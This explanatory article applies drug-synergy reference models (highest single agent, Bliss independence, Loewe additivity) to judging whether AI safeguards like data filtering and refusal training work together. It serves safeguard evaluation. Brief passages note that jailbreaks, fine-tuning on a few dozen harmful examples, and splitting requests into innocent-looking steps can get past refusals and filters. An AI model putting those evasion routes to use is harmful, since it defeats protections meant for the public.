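# Reference models for testing whether combined AI safety mitigations interact

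## What is being combined, and why a reference model is needed

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually combine several safeguards to keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks such as building a biological weapon. Two of these safeguards act during training. *Data filtering* removes material on a dangerous subject from the text the model learns from. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline harmful requests. If a developer has tested each one alone and found that it reduces harm, how much should the two reduce harm together?

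That depends on what the developer thinks would happen if neither safeguard affected how the other works. A *reference model* (also called a null model) makes this expectation explicit. It is a formula, not an AI system, that predicts the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts, assuming the parts do not interact. A combined reduction larger than the reference model predicts is called *synergy*, or a super-additive effect, and a smaller one is called *antagonism*, or a sub-additive effect. Pharmacologists, who often have to judge whether two drugs work better together than expected, have three standard reference models. These can disagree about the same data, so a claim of synergy is incomplete unless it names the model used.

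### Two kinds of filtering, and refusal training

People in AI safety use the word "filtering" for two quite different things.

Data filtering happens before the model is trained. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, searched each training document for terms on a blocklist and, in one version, used a classifier (a small model that sorts text) to choose which of the flagged documents to discard. They also found that models trained on the filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, rather than whole documents. In one variant, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

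Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not train models large enough to show truly dangerous capabilities. The effect of filtering depended heavily on the method. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as one trained with token replacement, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. Knowing that training data was filtered is therefore not enough to tell how strong the treatment was.

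A *run-time filter* is a separate classifier that blocks prompts or answers while the model is in use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several designs. A developer can ask an ordinary language model whether a text is harmful, train a model for the job (such as Meta's Llama Guard or Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers), or attach a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. A known weakness of filters that rely on an ordinary language model is that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts.

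Refusal training is the most conventional of these methods. In the supervised form described in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), developers mix ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, then train the model to give a higher probability to each token of the desired answer. The same paper, citing work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which human or AI judgements of the model's answers serve as a reward. Refusal training does not remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, adversarial prompts ("jailbreaks") can get around the training, and further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo it.

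A run-time filter leaves the model unchanged. It may catch some of the same crude requests as refusal training, but if a developer switches it off, the model will still refuse as before. Data filtering, by contrast, changes the model before refusal training is applied, so it may make refusal training more or less effective.

Evidence is mixed on whether filtering training data helps or hinders later refusal training. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies, including Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025), in which models that had seen less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic queries. One possible reason is that a model needs to know something about a subject to recognise a request it should refuse. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in their own work, where models trained with token filtering generalised from refusal training better than the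 unfiltered model did. Both findings may well be right, because toxicity is largely a manner of speaking, whereas the medical content Rathi and Radford filtered is a body of knowledge. The first finding suggests that combining filtering with refusal training would be antagonistic and the second that it would be synergistic, so a developer cannot rule out either in advance.

### Harm rate, arms and fractional reduction

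A tester makes a fixed set of attempts to get harmful output, and the *harm rate* is the share that succeed. An experiment on two safeguards has four conditions, or *arms*. The numbers in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Arm | Data filtering | Refusal training | Harm rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | no | no | h0 | 50% |
| Filtering alone | yes | no | hF | 20% |
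| Refusal training alone | no | yes | hR | 15% |
| Both | yes | yes | hFR | unknown until measured |

The *fractional reduction* is the share of the baseline harm rate that a safeguard removes. For filtering it is 1 − hF/h0, which in the example is 1 − 20/50, or 60%. For refusal training it is 1 − 15/50, or 70%. The measure is negative if a safeguard raises the harm rate, and it is undefined if the baseline harm rate is zero.

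With a run-time filter, the four arms take little compute, because the tester needs only one model with refusal training and one without, and can run each with the filter on and off. With data filtering, the tester needs two pretraining runs, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is very expensive for a large model.

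### Why the percentages cannot be added

Adding the reductions that two safeguards achieve alone does not reliably predict their combined effect in the absence of interaction, because the sum can exceed 100%. In the example, the sum is 60% + 70% = 130%, which predicts an impossible harm rate of 50% × (1 − 1.3) = −15%. Any experimental result would then count as antagonism, because even a combination that eliminated every harmful output would achieve a reduction of only 100%, 30 points below the prediction.

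Adding up the attempts that each safeguard stops alone overstates the combined effect when some attempts are counted twice. Suppose 100 attempts all succeed against the unprotected model, filtering alone stops 60 of them, and refusal training alone stops 70. Because 60 and 70 add up to 130, at least 30 of the 100 attempts must be ones that both safeguards would stop when used alone. The overlap could be as large as 60, in which case filtering adds nothing to refusal training. So if each safeguard still stops whatever it stopped alone, the pair will stop between 70 and 100 attempts.

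Adding the effects of separate mitigations can overestimate their combined effect even when the sum stays under 100%. Suppose a run-time filter always blocks the same 30% of harmful outputs, and a developer installs an identical copy behind it. Adding the two effects gives a 60% reduction, but the actual reduction is still 30%, and nobody would say that the copies were interfering with each other.

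The developer lacks a principled way to decide which point between 70 and 100 counts as "no interaction". The separate results for the two safeguards do not determine that point, so the developer must assume something about how the safeguards work. The combined result can also fall outside this range. For example, the pair may stop fewer than 70 if filtering spoils the refusal training.

### What developers publish

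The Frontier Model Forum says developers should not use data filtering in isolation, partly because a model can piece together a dangerous capability from training text that looks harmless. Another reason is that much dangerous knowledge is also useful, so removing all of it would ruin the model for medicine or computer security. The forum also says developers test safeguards singly to find weak components, and together to find failures that can arise even when each component works properly alone.

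Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an example of a published account that falls far short of the four arms. Beam is a large open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Reflection AI combined data filtering with two stages of safety training. It first trained a version of the model on example answers, 1.6% of them related to safety, and then applied reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It then merged this version with another trained for capability. On the company's own tests, Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests.

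Testing for interaction requires four numbers, and that is one of them, equivalent to an hFR of roughly 11%. The safety chapter has no figure for a Beam without filtering, without safety training, or without both. It does compare stages of post-training. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, and the merger then lowered it by 4.4%. But all of those versions descend from the same filtered pretraining run, so comparing them doesn't show what the filter contributed. To measure that, Reflection AI would have had to pretrain a second 501-billion-parameter model just as a control.

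The filter was also mild for this purpose. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and elsewhere in the chapter mentions excluding operational material on cyberattacks. It plans to tailor filtering to individual harms in future models. "Data filtering plus refusal training" is a fair label for Beam, but the 88.9% is not evidence about filtering out, say, knowledge of pathogens.

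Another difficulty with Beam's tests is what they count as harm. In the test behind the 88.9%, any attempt to answer a harmful request is a failure, even if the answer leaves out the harmful details. Reflection AI calls this scoring conservative, which is true for judging refusals, but it is close to useless for judging data filtering. Filtering works by keeping the model ignorant, and an ignorant model that tries to help but gets the science wrong fails this test just as an expert model would. Filtering therefore appears to remove almost no harm, and the combination looks no better than refusal training alone. A fairer measure would grade what the answer contains. Gray Swan, a security-testing firm that examined Beam, did this for biology and chemistry, with a points system for specific operational details.

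A safeguard's measured effect can also differ greatly depending on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. Gray Swan reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Suppose that attempts succeed independently and that a safeguard cuts the chance of success from 5% to 2%. The reduction per attempt is 60%, but the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds falls only from nearly 100% to about 98%, a reduction of less than 2%. The harm rate defined above counts attempts, so a per-scenario result needs converting before it is used in the same formula.

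### Another use of the word "synergy"

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a defense against one risk changes a model's exposure to other risks, such as whether training a model to avoid harmful content makes it more likely to leak private data. They ran each model with and without its defense five times, with matching random seeds, and calculated the relative change in each risk that the defense did not target. They called a statistically significant rise a "Conflict", a significant fall a "Synergy", and anything else "Inconclusive". Over 166 comparisons on 32 defended models, they counted 83 Conflicts and 45 Synergies. These Synergies are effects of a defense on risks it does not target, so they are not evidence that safeguards reinforce each other.

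These results concern one defense and two risks, whereas whether filtering and refusal training interact is a question about two defenses and one risk. Each model in the study has a single defense, and Meng and colleagues deliberately left out system-level filtering, so the study has no counterpart to hFR. Their rule also can't be applied unchanged, because it compares the defended model with the undefended one. By that standard, any pair of safeguards that lowered harm at all would show synergy, even if one of them did nothing.

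The study is still somewhat relevant because it shows how much side effects depend on the model. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised one privacy risk by 28.3% in the smallest Llama model tested but lowered it by 8.9% in a larger Llama and by 3.3% in a Gemma model. If the side effects of one defense can change sign between models, the interaction of two defenses probably can too.

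### The three reference models

Pharmacology's three standard reference models define "no interaction" differently. *Highest single agent* (HSA) predicts that the combination does only as well as the better safeguard alone. *Bliss independence* predicts that each safeguard removes the same fraction of harm whether or not the other is present. *Loewe additivity* predicts that one safeguard can replace the other at an exchange rate set by their separate dose-response curves. These curves show how harm falls as each safeguard gets stronger, for instance as a developer removes more of the training data or adds more refusal examples.

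## Highest single agent and Bliss independence

Highest single agent (HSA) and Bliss independence need only one measurement per arm, so a tester can use them after trying each safeguard at a single strength. Loewe additivity needs full dose-response curves. *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015), a review of the pharmacological methods, puts the minimum for HSA and Bliss at three or four data points. For data filtering, Loewe additivity takes much more compute than HSA or Bliss because each extra strength requires another pretraining run.

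Suppose a tester makes the same 100 attempts to get harmful output from four versions of a model. Forty attempts succeed with neither safeguard (h0 = 40%), 20 with filtering alone (hF = 20%), 10 with refusal training alone (hR = 10%), and 7 with both. The combined result is synergy under HSA but antagonism under Bliss.

### Highest single agent

HSA predicts that the pair will do exactly as well as its better member:

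hFR = min(hF, hR)

In the example, this is min(20%, 10%) = 10%. The observed 7% is lower, so the pair shows synergy by this standard. Pharmacologists usually measure the size of the effect rather than the remaining harm, so they take the maximum instead of the minimum. *Searching for Drug Synergy in Complex Dose–Response Landscapes* defines the HSA prediction as the larger of the two single-drug effects. Here the fractional reductions are 50% for filtering and 75% for refusal training, so HSA predicts 75%.

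Foucquier and Guedj also call this model "Gaddum's noninteraction", after the pharmacologist John Henry Gaddum, whose textbook *Pharmacology* appeared in 1940. Other papers, including *A Bayesian approach to study synergistic interaction effects* (2019), credit a 1989 paper by Berenbaum.

HSA is exactly right for the earlier case of a run-time filter with an identical copy behind it, since the copy blocks nothing new.

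### Bliss independence

Bliss (1939), in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, wanted to predict how deadly a mixture of poisons would be from how deadly each poison is alone. Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, went back to the original texts and found that Bliss meant his independence rule for poisons with different toxic actions. If two such poisons act independently, the share of the population that survives both is the share that survives one multiplied by the share that survives the other.

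Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif (2017), in *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, derive the rule from elementary probability, and their derivation carries over to safeguards. Take only the 40 attempts that succeed against the undefended model. Filtering stops 20 of them, so the probability that it stops a randomly chosen one, P(F), is 50%. Refusal training stops 30, so P(R) is 75%. The probability that at least one of the safeguards stops the attempt is

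P(F or R) = P(F) + P(R) − P(F and R)

The subtraction avoids double counting the attempts that both safeguards would stop. If the safeguards are independent, whether one stops an attempt does not change the probability that the other does, so P(F and R) is P(F) × P(R), or 37.5%. The combined probability is then 50% + 75% − 37.5% = 87.5%. The pair therefore stops 35 of the 40 attempts and lets 5 through, so Bliss predicts a harm rate of 5%. The observed rate of 7% is higher, so the model classifies the interaction as antagonistic.

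There is a shorter route through the attempts that get past each safeguard. Filtering lets through half of the harmful attempts and refusal training a quarter, so together they should let through a half of a quarter, or one eighth, and one eighth of 40% is 5%. In symbols:

hFR = h0 × (hF/h0) × (hR/h0) = hF × hR / h0

Dividing both sides by hR gives hFR/hR = hF/h0, which means filtering removes the same fraction of harm whether or not the model has had refusal training. Filtering cuts the harm rate from 40% to 20% without refusal training, so it should cut the rate from 10% to 5% with refusal training.

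*Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) points out that Bliss is an additive model on a logarithmic scale, because multiplying surviving fractions is the same as adding their logarithms. In the example, filtering halves the harm once and refusal training halves it twice. Halvings can be added, unlike the percentages removed, so the pair should halve the harm three times, from 40% to 20% to 10% to 5%.

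The scale also affects how serious a departure from Bliss looks. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* measures interaction as the observed effect minus the Bliss effect, which here is 82.5% − 87.5%, a shortfall of 5 percentage points. The *interaction ratio*, hFR × h0 / (hF × hR), compares harm rates instead and equals 1 when Bliss holds. In the example it is 7 × 40 / (20 × 10) = 1.4, so the pair lets through 40% more harm than Bliss predicts. Both are correct, but a developer worried about the attempts that get through will care more about the ratio.

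In 1992, researchers agreed in Saariselkä, Finland, that anyone claiming synergy should name the reference model, as in "Bliss synergy" (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015, *What is synergy?*). By this convention, the example shows HSA synergy and Bliss antagonism.

### Why Bliss divides by the baseline

Multiplying the two harm rates directly (20% × 10% = 2%) gives the correct Bliss prediction only if the undefended model produces harmful output every time.

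The undefended model in the example fails to produce harm in 60 of the 100 attempts, perhaps because the prompt was badly worded or the model didn't know the answer. Those 60 attempts also count as harmless in the arms with one safeguard, even though the safeguard didn't make them harmless. The 20% harm rate with filtering is 40% × 50%, the chance that the undefended model produces harm times the chance that filtering lets it through. The 10% rate with refusal training is 40% × 25%. Multiplying the two rates counts the 40% twice, and dividing by h0 removes the extra 40%.

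If two safeguards do nothing, each leaves the harm rate at 40%. Multiplying these rates without dividing by the baseline gives 40% × 40% = 16%, which wrongly implies that the two safeguards together remove more than half of the harm. Dividing by the 40% baseline gives the correct prediction, 40% × 40% / 40% = 40%.

The error grows as the baseline h0 falls. The undivided product is too low by a factor of 2.5 when h0 is 40%, and by a factor of 10 when h0 is 10%. A tester who forgot to divide by h0 would find apparent antagonism between almost any two mitigations tested on a model that rarely produces harm without them.

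Pharmacologists deal with the same problem by expressing each result relative to an untreated control. *Additive Dose Response Models* sets the untreated response to 1 before multiplying. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs that each hold tumour growth to 40% of the control. Bliss predicts that the combination will hold it to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16% of the control. Multiplying that fraction by the control's growth gives the predicted growth in absolute terms, and the resulting formula is the same as the one for hFR.

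### Overlap between the safeguards

HSA, Bliss and simple addition make different assumptions about the overlap between two safeguards, which is the number of attempts that both would stop when used separately. Filtering alone stops 20 of the 40 harmful attempts, and refusal training alone stops 30. If the pair stops every attempt that at least one safeguard would stop alone, it stops 20 + 30 minus the overlap.

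| Assumption | Attempts both would stop | Attempts the pair stops | Harmful attempts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap (simple addition) | 0 | 50 | −10 (impossible) |
| Smallest possible overlap | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Statistical independence (Bliss) | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| Observed result | 17 | 33 | 7 |
| Complete overlap (HSA) | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Under HSA, refusal training alone would stop every attempt that filtering stops. Under Bliss, filtering catches half of the attempts that refusal training misses, the same share it catches of all attempts. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* gives a similar intuition for antiviral drugs, where one drug intercepts targets that the other has missed. Two drugs that inhibit 50% and 60% of the targets alone should therefore inhibit 80% together.

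Simple addition assumes no overlap, but it works as an approximation when both effects are tiny. *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* notes that for tumour risks of one to ten in a million, adding the risks gives almost the same answer as the formula for independent events, because hardly anyone would be affected by both chemicals. Safeguards worth deploying usually have much larger effects.

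The table holds only if each safeguard still stops whatever it stopped alone. Refusal training removes 75% of the harm from the unfiltered model but only 65% from the filtered one, where harm drops from 20% to 7%. This could be because the attempts that get past filtering are also harder for refusal training to stop, or because filtering has made the model worse at refusing. The four harm rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

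### Adding a correlation term

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for any amount of overlap. Suppose two safeguards face the same inputs and fail on shares p1 and p2 of them. The share on which both fail is

p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures. It is zero if they fail independently, positive if they tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any data of this kind and requires no assumption about how the safeguards work.

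For the 40 harmful attempts, p1 is 0.5 for filtering and p2 is 0.25 for refusal training. Their product is 0.125, and the square root in the denominator of ρ is about 0.217. The observed 7 attempts are 17.5% of the 40, so ρ is (0.175 − 0.125) / 0.217, or about 0.23. Bliss independence corresponds to a ρ of zero. Complete overlap between the failures would give a ρ of only about 0.58 because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note, ρ cannot reach 1 unless the two failure rates are equal. A correlation of 0.5 could be close to the maximum for one pair of safeguards and far from it for another.

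The value of ρ also depends on which attempts the tester includes. Over all 100 attempts, the failure rates are 20% and 10%, their product is 2%, and the square root is 0.12. The Bliss prediction of 5% corresponds to a ρ of 0.03 / 0.12 = 0.25. This correlation comes entirely from the 60 attempts that never produce harm, on which both safeguards appear to succeed, and not from any greater similarity between the safeguards. Dividing by h0 corrects for these attempts.

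Bliss himself allowed for correlation. His paper says that the toxicity of a mixture depends on the toxicity of its parts and on the "association of susceptibilities" to them, and that a high association makes the mixture less toxic. An insect hardy enough to survive one poison may be more likely to survive the other. Vakil and Trappe (2019), in *Drug Combinations*, give his formula as

combined effect = E1 + E2 × (1 − E1) × (1 − r)

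where E1 is the effect of the stronger agent, E2 is the effect of the weaker one, and r is the association. With r = 0 this is the usual Bliss formula, and with r = 1 it reduces to E1, which is the HSA prediction. What people now call Bliss independence is therefore one special case of Bliss's own model, and HSA is another.

This version is convenient because r always runs from 0 at Bliss to 1 at HSA. In the example, E1 is 0.75 and E2 is 0.5, so an r of 0.4 gives a combined effect of 82.5%, or a harm rate of 7%, which is two fifths of the way from Bliss (5%) to HSA (10%). Unlike ρ, however, an r between 0 and 1 can't describe a pair that does better than Bliss or worse than its stronger member.

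Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that their identity covers safeguards that judge the same input in parallel. In a real system, one safeguard may alter the prompt before the next receives it. Data filtering raises a similar problem because it changes the model that refusal training is then applied to.

### Prompts of mixed difficulty

Two safeguards can work independently on every prompt and still look antagonistic when a tester pools the results, simply because some prompts are harder to stop than others.

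Suppose the undefended model always produces harm, so we don't need to divide by h0, and that half of the prompts are hard and half are easy. Each safeguard fails on 90% of the hard prompts and 10% of the easy ones, and within each half the safeguards fail independently of each other.

| Prompts | Filtering fails | Refusal training fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard half | 90% | 90% | 81% |
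| Easy half | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| All prompts | 50% | 50% | 41% |

Each safeguard fails half the time overall, so Bliss applied to the pooled rates predicts both will fail on 50% × 50% = 25% of prompts. The true figure is 41%, which gives an interaction ratio of 1.64. A tester looking only at the bottom row would report strong antagonism, even though neither safeguard makes the other worse on any prompt.

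The gap of 16 percentage points is the covariance of the two failure rates across prompts, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue more generally that some harmful requests get past a model more easily than others, and that this alone correlates any two safeguards, however differently they work. If instead the prompts that are hard for filtering were easy for refusal training and vice versa, both would fail on 90% × 10% = 9% of prompts, and the pooled data would show synergy.

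A milder mixture is enough to explain the 7% in the running example. Of the 40 harmful attempts, 20 might be hard and 20 easy. If filtering lets through 75% of the hard attempts and 25% of the easy ones, and refusal training lets through 45% and 5%, then they still let through 20 and 10 attempts when used alone. If the safeguards are independent within each group, together they let through an average of 6.75 hard attempts and 0.25 easy ones, for a total of 7.

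The remedy is to apply Bliss to each group of prompts separately and then average the predictions. In the table, this gives the correct 41%, the average of 81% and 1%. The method works only to the extent that the groups capture the differences in difficulty, because any variation in difficulty left within a group will still look like interaction.

The pooled Bliss formula can still hold when prompts differ in how readily the undefended model answers them. Suppose the undefended model produces harm on 60% of attempts with one half of the prompts and 20% with the other half, while filtering always halves the harm and refusal training always quarters it. With both safeguards, the harm rates are 7.5% and 2.5%, which average to 5%, as the formula predicts. The bias appears when the fractions of harm that the two safeguards remove vary together across prompts.

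The pooled shortfall still matters to a developer, because the pair in the table lets through 41% of the harmful requests and anyone who relied on the 25% would be overconfident. But a developer would be wrong to conclude that the safeguards interfere with each other and to try to fix that interference.

### When a safeguard raises harm

A safeguard sometimes increases harm. Suppose filtering raises the harm rate in the example from 40% to 50%, while refusal training still lowers it to 10%. The fractional reduction for filtering is then 1 − 50/40, or −25%.

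HSA predicts min(50%, 10%) = 10%, the same as before. It ignores how much the worse safeguard raises harm on its own. Bliss predicts 50% × 10% / 40% = 12.5%, because it multiplies the harm that remains after refusal training by 1.25, the factor by which the worse safeguard raises harm on its own.

This reverses the usual order of the two predictions. Tang and colleagues show that the Bliss effect is never smaller than the HSA effect, but their proof assumes that both agents have effects between 0 and 1. When one safeguard raises harm, Bliss becomes the more lenient standard. An observed harm rate of 11% would count as synergy under Bliss and antagonism under HSA, the opposite of how the 7% was classified.

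The Bliss formula also loses its basis in probability, because a safeguard can't let through 125% of the harmful attempts. Foucquier and Guedj list the restriction to effects between 0 and 1 among the Bliss model's main limitations. Some attempts that were harmless against the undefended model now succeed, and using the formula means assuming that refusal training stops three quarters of these new successes, as it does of the old ones. The data from the separate arms don't support that assumption. The result can still be read as a statement about ratios ("filtering multiplies harm by 1.25 with or without refusal training"), but not about overlap.

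If both safeguards raise harm, the formulas can give absurd results. With hF at 70% and hR at 80%, Bliss predicts a harm rate of 140%. With hF at 50% and hR at 60%, HSA predicts 50%, so a pair that produced 45% would count as synergistic despite being worse than the 40% rate with no safeguards. A tester can avoid the HSA error by including h0 in the minimum, which lowers the prediction to 40%.

### Objections and replies

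Critics of HSA say that its threshold for synergy is too low. Foucquier and Guedj argue that beating the better drug shows that a combination is useful but gives very limited evidence of synergy. In the running example, if filtering and refusal training were perfectly independent, the pair would reach 5% and easily beat the HSA prediction of 10% without any interaction. *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma* also warns that the low threshold can make results look too optimistic. Tang and colleagues observe that researchers tend to favour whichever model predicts the smaller combined effect, because it makes strong synergy easier to find.

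HSA addresses a practical question that Bliss does not. A developer who already has refusal training wants to know whether adding filtering is worth the expense, and the fall from 10% to 7% is the relevant number whether or not it counts as antagonism under Bliss. HSA is also useful for detecting failure. When both safeguards reduce harm, a pair that does worse than its better member is also antagonistic under Bliss. Tang and colleagues show that the same is true under Loewe additivity if the effects rise steadily with dose.

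Foucquier and Guedj make an exception to their criticism for pairs in which one drug has no effect at any dose. If such a combination does better than the other drug alone, that is good evidence of synergy. Similarly, when one mitigation has no effect alone, so that hF equals h0, the Bliss prediction reduces to hR, which is also the HSA prediction as long as refusal training doesn't raise harm.

Critics of Bliss usually object that independence is a strong assumption and often a false one. Roell and colleagues cite Gessner's argument that a large proportion of drug pairs may not act independently. Foucquier and Guedj add that a method for detecting synergy shouldn't depend on knowing how the drugs work, since researchers often don't know. If anything, independence is harder to justify for safeguards, because prompts nearly always differ in difficulty.

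Tang and colleagues reply that people can use a reference model without believing its assumption. They use reference models to pick out promising combinations for further study, and think it a mistake to infer a mechanism from the result. This is a good defence of using Bliss to compare many pairs of safeguards. It doesn't support a developer's claim that filtering makes refusal training work better, because that claim is about mechanism, and the developer would first have to rule out prompt difficulty as the explanation. Critics also object that Bliss can indicate synergy when an agent is combined with itself, although *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations* answers that such a pair violates the independence assumption.

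## Loewe additivity

Loewe additivity starts from the case that Bliss independence handles badly, an agent combined with itself, which pharmacologists call a *sham combination*. Two half doses of a drug are one full dose, so the halves have not interacted, whatever their combined effect. The pharmacologist Siegfried Walter Loewe applied the same reasoning to pairs of different agents. If two agents don't interact, a tester should be able to replace some of one with some of the other, as if both were doses of a single agent.

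The tester has to know what each agent does alone at many doses to work out how much of one replaces a given amount of the other.

### Dose-response curves

A *dose-response curve* gives the effect of an agent at every dose. Here, the effect E is the fractional reduction in harm, and the dose is the strength of the safeguard, which is harder to quantify than the dose of a drug.

Pharmacologists usually fit a *Hill curve*, which according to *Additive Dose Response Models* matches many sources of data well:

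E = Emax × dⁿ / (dⁿ + Kⁿ)

Here d is the dose, Emax is the largest effect the agent can have, K is the dose that produces half of Emax, and n (the Hill coefficient) sets how steep the curve is. For an agent with an Emax of 100%, a K of 4 and an n of 2, two units remove 4 / (4 + 16) = 20% of harm, and four units remove 16 / (16 + 16) = 50%.

Suppose a tester combines two units of this agent from one bottle with two from another, thinking they are different drugs. Each dose alone removes 20%, so the tester adds the effects and expects 40%. The pair removes 50%, and the tester reports synergy even though both bottles hold the same drug. A poster from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2004) uses a sham combination like this to show that adding effects works only when both dose-response curves are straight lines.

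Bliss and HSA fail the same test. For the two bottles, Bliss predicts 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% and HSA predicts 20%, so both indicate synergy too. Bliss can also wrongly indicate antagonism between two doses of the same drug. If n is 1 instead of 2, four units remove 50% and eight units remove 67%, but Bliss predicts 75% for two doses of four units.

### Loewe's equation

Suppose 4 units of agent A remove 60% of harm, and so do 10 units of agent B. If A and B don't interact, replacing 2 of the 4 units of A with an equivalent amount of B should leave the effect unchanged. Ten units of B are equivalent to 4 of A, so 5 units of B are equivalent to 2 of A. Two units of A with 5 of B should therefore remove 60% of harm.

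To write this generally, let A(E) and B(E) be the doses that reach effect E alone. Each unit of B is worth A(E)/B(E) units of A. A combination of a units of A and b units of B reaches E if, after converting B into A, the total comes to A(E):

a + b × A(E)/B(E) = A(E)

Dividing by A(E) gives Loewe's equation:

a/A(E) + b/B(E) = 1

Each term is the share of a sufficient dose that the tester has supplied. In the example, the shares are 2/4 and 5/10, which add up to 1.

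Foucquier and Guedj separate the two principles behind the equation. Dose equivalence means that doses with the same effect can replace each other. The sham combination principle means that the tester can convert a dose of A into B and add it to the B already present. De Mulder and Kuiper (2020), in *A foundation for reference models for drug combinations*, try to derive the equation from something more basic. They call the 2 missing units of A the *complementary dose* and define non-interaction to mean that complementary doses stay complementary after conversion into the other drug. Unlike the conversion above, their matrix version of the argument works only if both drugs require the same dose for every effect, a condition they call "very severe".

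On a graph with the dose of A on one axis and the dose of B on the other, the equation for a 60% effect is a straight line from 4 units of A alone to 10 units of B alone. It passes through 3 units of A with 2.5 of B, and through 1 unit of A with 7.5 of B. Pharmacologists call a line of equal effect an *isobole*. Each effect level has its own isobole, because A(E) and B(E) change with E.

Nyhoegen and colleagues trace the idea of Loewe additivity to Wilhelm Frei, who published more than ten years before Loewe's first paper on additivity in 1926. Frei imagined giving five sixths of an effective dose of one drug with one sixth of an effective dose of another. If the doses add, the mixture has the same effect as a full dose of either drug, which Frei called "iso-additivity". If the effects add ("hetero-additivity"), the result can be different. Loewe had read Frei by 1928, when he published the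 equation, and he accepted that additivity can have more than one meaning. He also warned that a pair of drugs whose effects add can look synergistic or antagonistic on an isobole graph.

### The combination index

The left side of Loewe's equation also serves as a measure of interaction. The tester finds doses that actually produce an effect E together and calculates

combination index = a/A(E) + b/B(E)

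An index of 1 means no interaction, an index below 1 means synergy, and an index above 1 means antagonism. If 1 unit of A with 2.5 of B removes 60% of harm, the index is 1/4 + 2.5/10 = 0.5. If removing the same 60% takes 3 units of A with 7.5 of B, the index is 1.5. On the graph, synergy bends the measured isobole inwards from the straight line, towards the origin, and antagonism bends it outwards.

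An index of 0.5 means that half the expected dose is enough, not that the effect is twice what Loewe additivity predicts. If 1 unit of A with 2.5 of B removes 60% of harm, as observed, the index is 0.5 whether A and B both have Hill curves with an n of 1 or an n of 4. But Loewe additivity predicts a 43% reduction when n is 1, so the observed 60% is moderately above the prediction. When n is 4, it predicts only 9%, so 60% is far above it.

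The index also applies only to the doses at which the tester measured it. A pair can be synergistic at a 20% effect and antagonistic at 80%. In a 2019 paper, also titled *Additive Dose Response Models*, Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes therefore scored whole grids of doses by the volume between the predicted and measured surfaces. This score agreed better with existing labels of synergy and antagonism for every reference model they tried on one drug screen, and for most of them on another.

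### Predicting an effect from two curves

Calculating an index is easy because the tester knows E. Predicting the effect of a given pair of doses is harder because E is unknown and appears in both terms of the equation, so in most cases a computer has to find it by trial and error.

Take two new agents, C and D, that can each remove all harm at a high enough dose. C has a K of 8 and an n of 1, and D has a K of 20 and an n of 2. Rearranging their Hill curves gives the dose of each that reaches effect E alone:

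C(E) = 8 × E/(1 − E)

D(E) = 20 × √(E/(1 − E))

To predict the effect of 6 units of C with 10 of D, the tester tries different values of E until the shares add up to 1.

| Trial effect | C needed alone | D needed alone | 6/C(E) + 10/D(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 20.0 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 24.5 | 0.91 |
| 57% | 10.6 | 23.0 | 1.00 |

At 50% the sum is above 1, so the doses are more than enough and the predicted effect must be higher. At 60% the sum is below 1, so the doses are not enough. Larger effects need larger doses, so the sum falls as E rises and equals 1 at only one value of E. Loewe additivity therefore predicts an effect of 57%.

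### When the equation has no answer, or two

Loewe's equation works only for effects that each agent can reach on its own. Pharmacologists call the agent with the higher maximum effect the *full agent* and the other the *partial agent*. Data filtering could well be a partial agent, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

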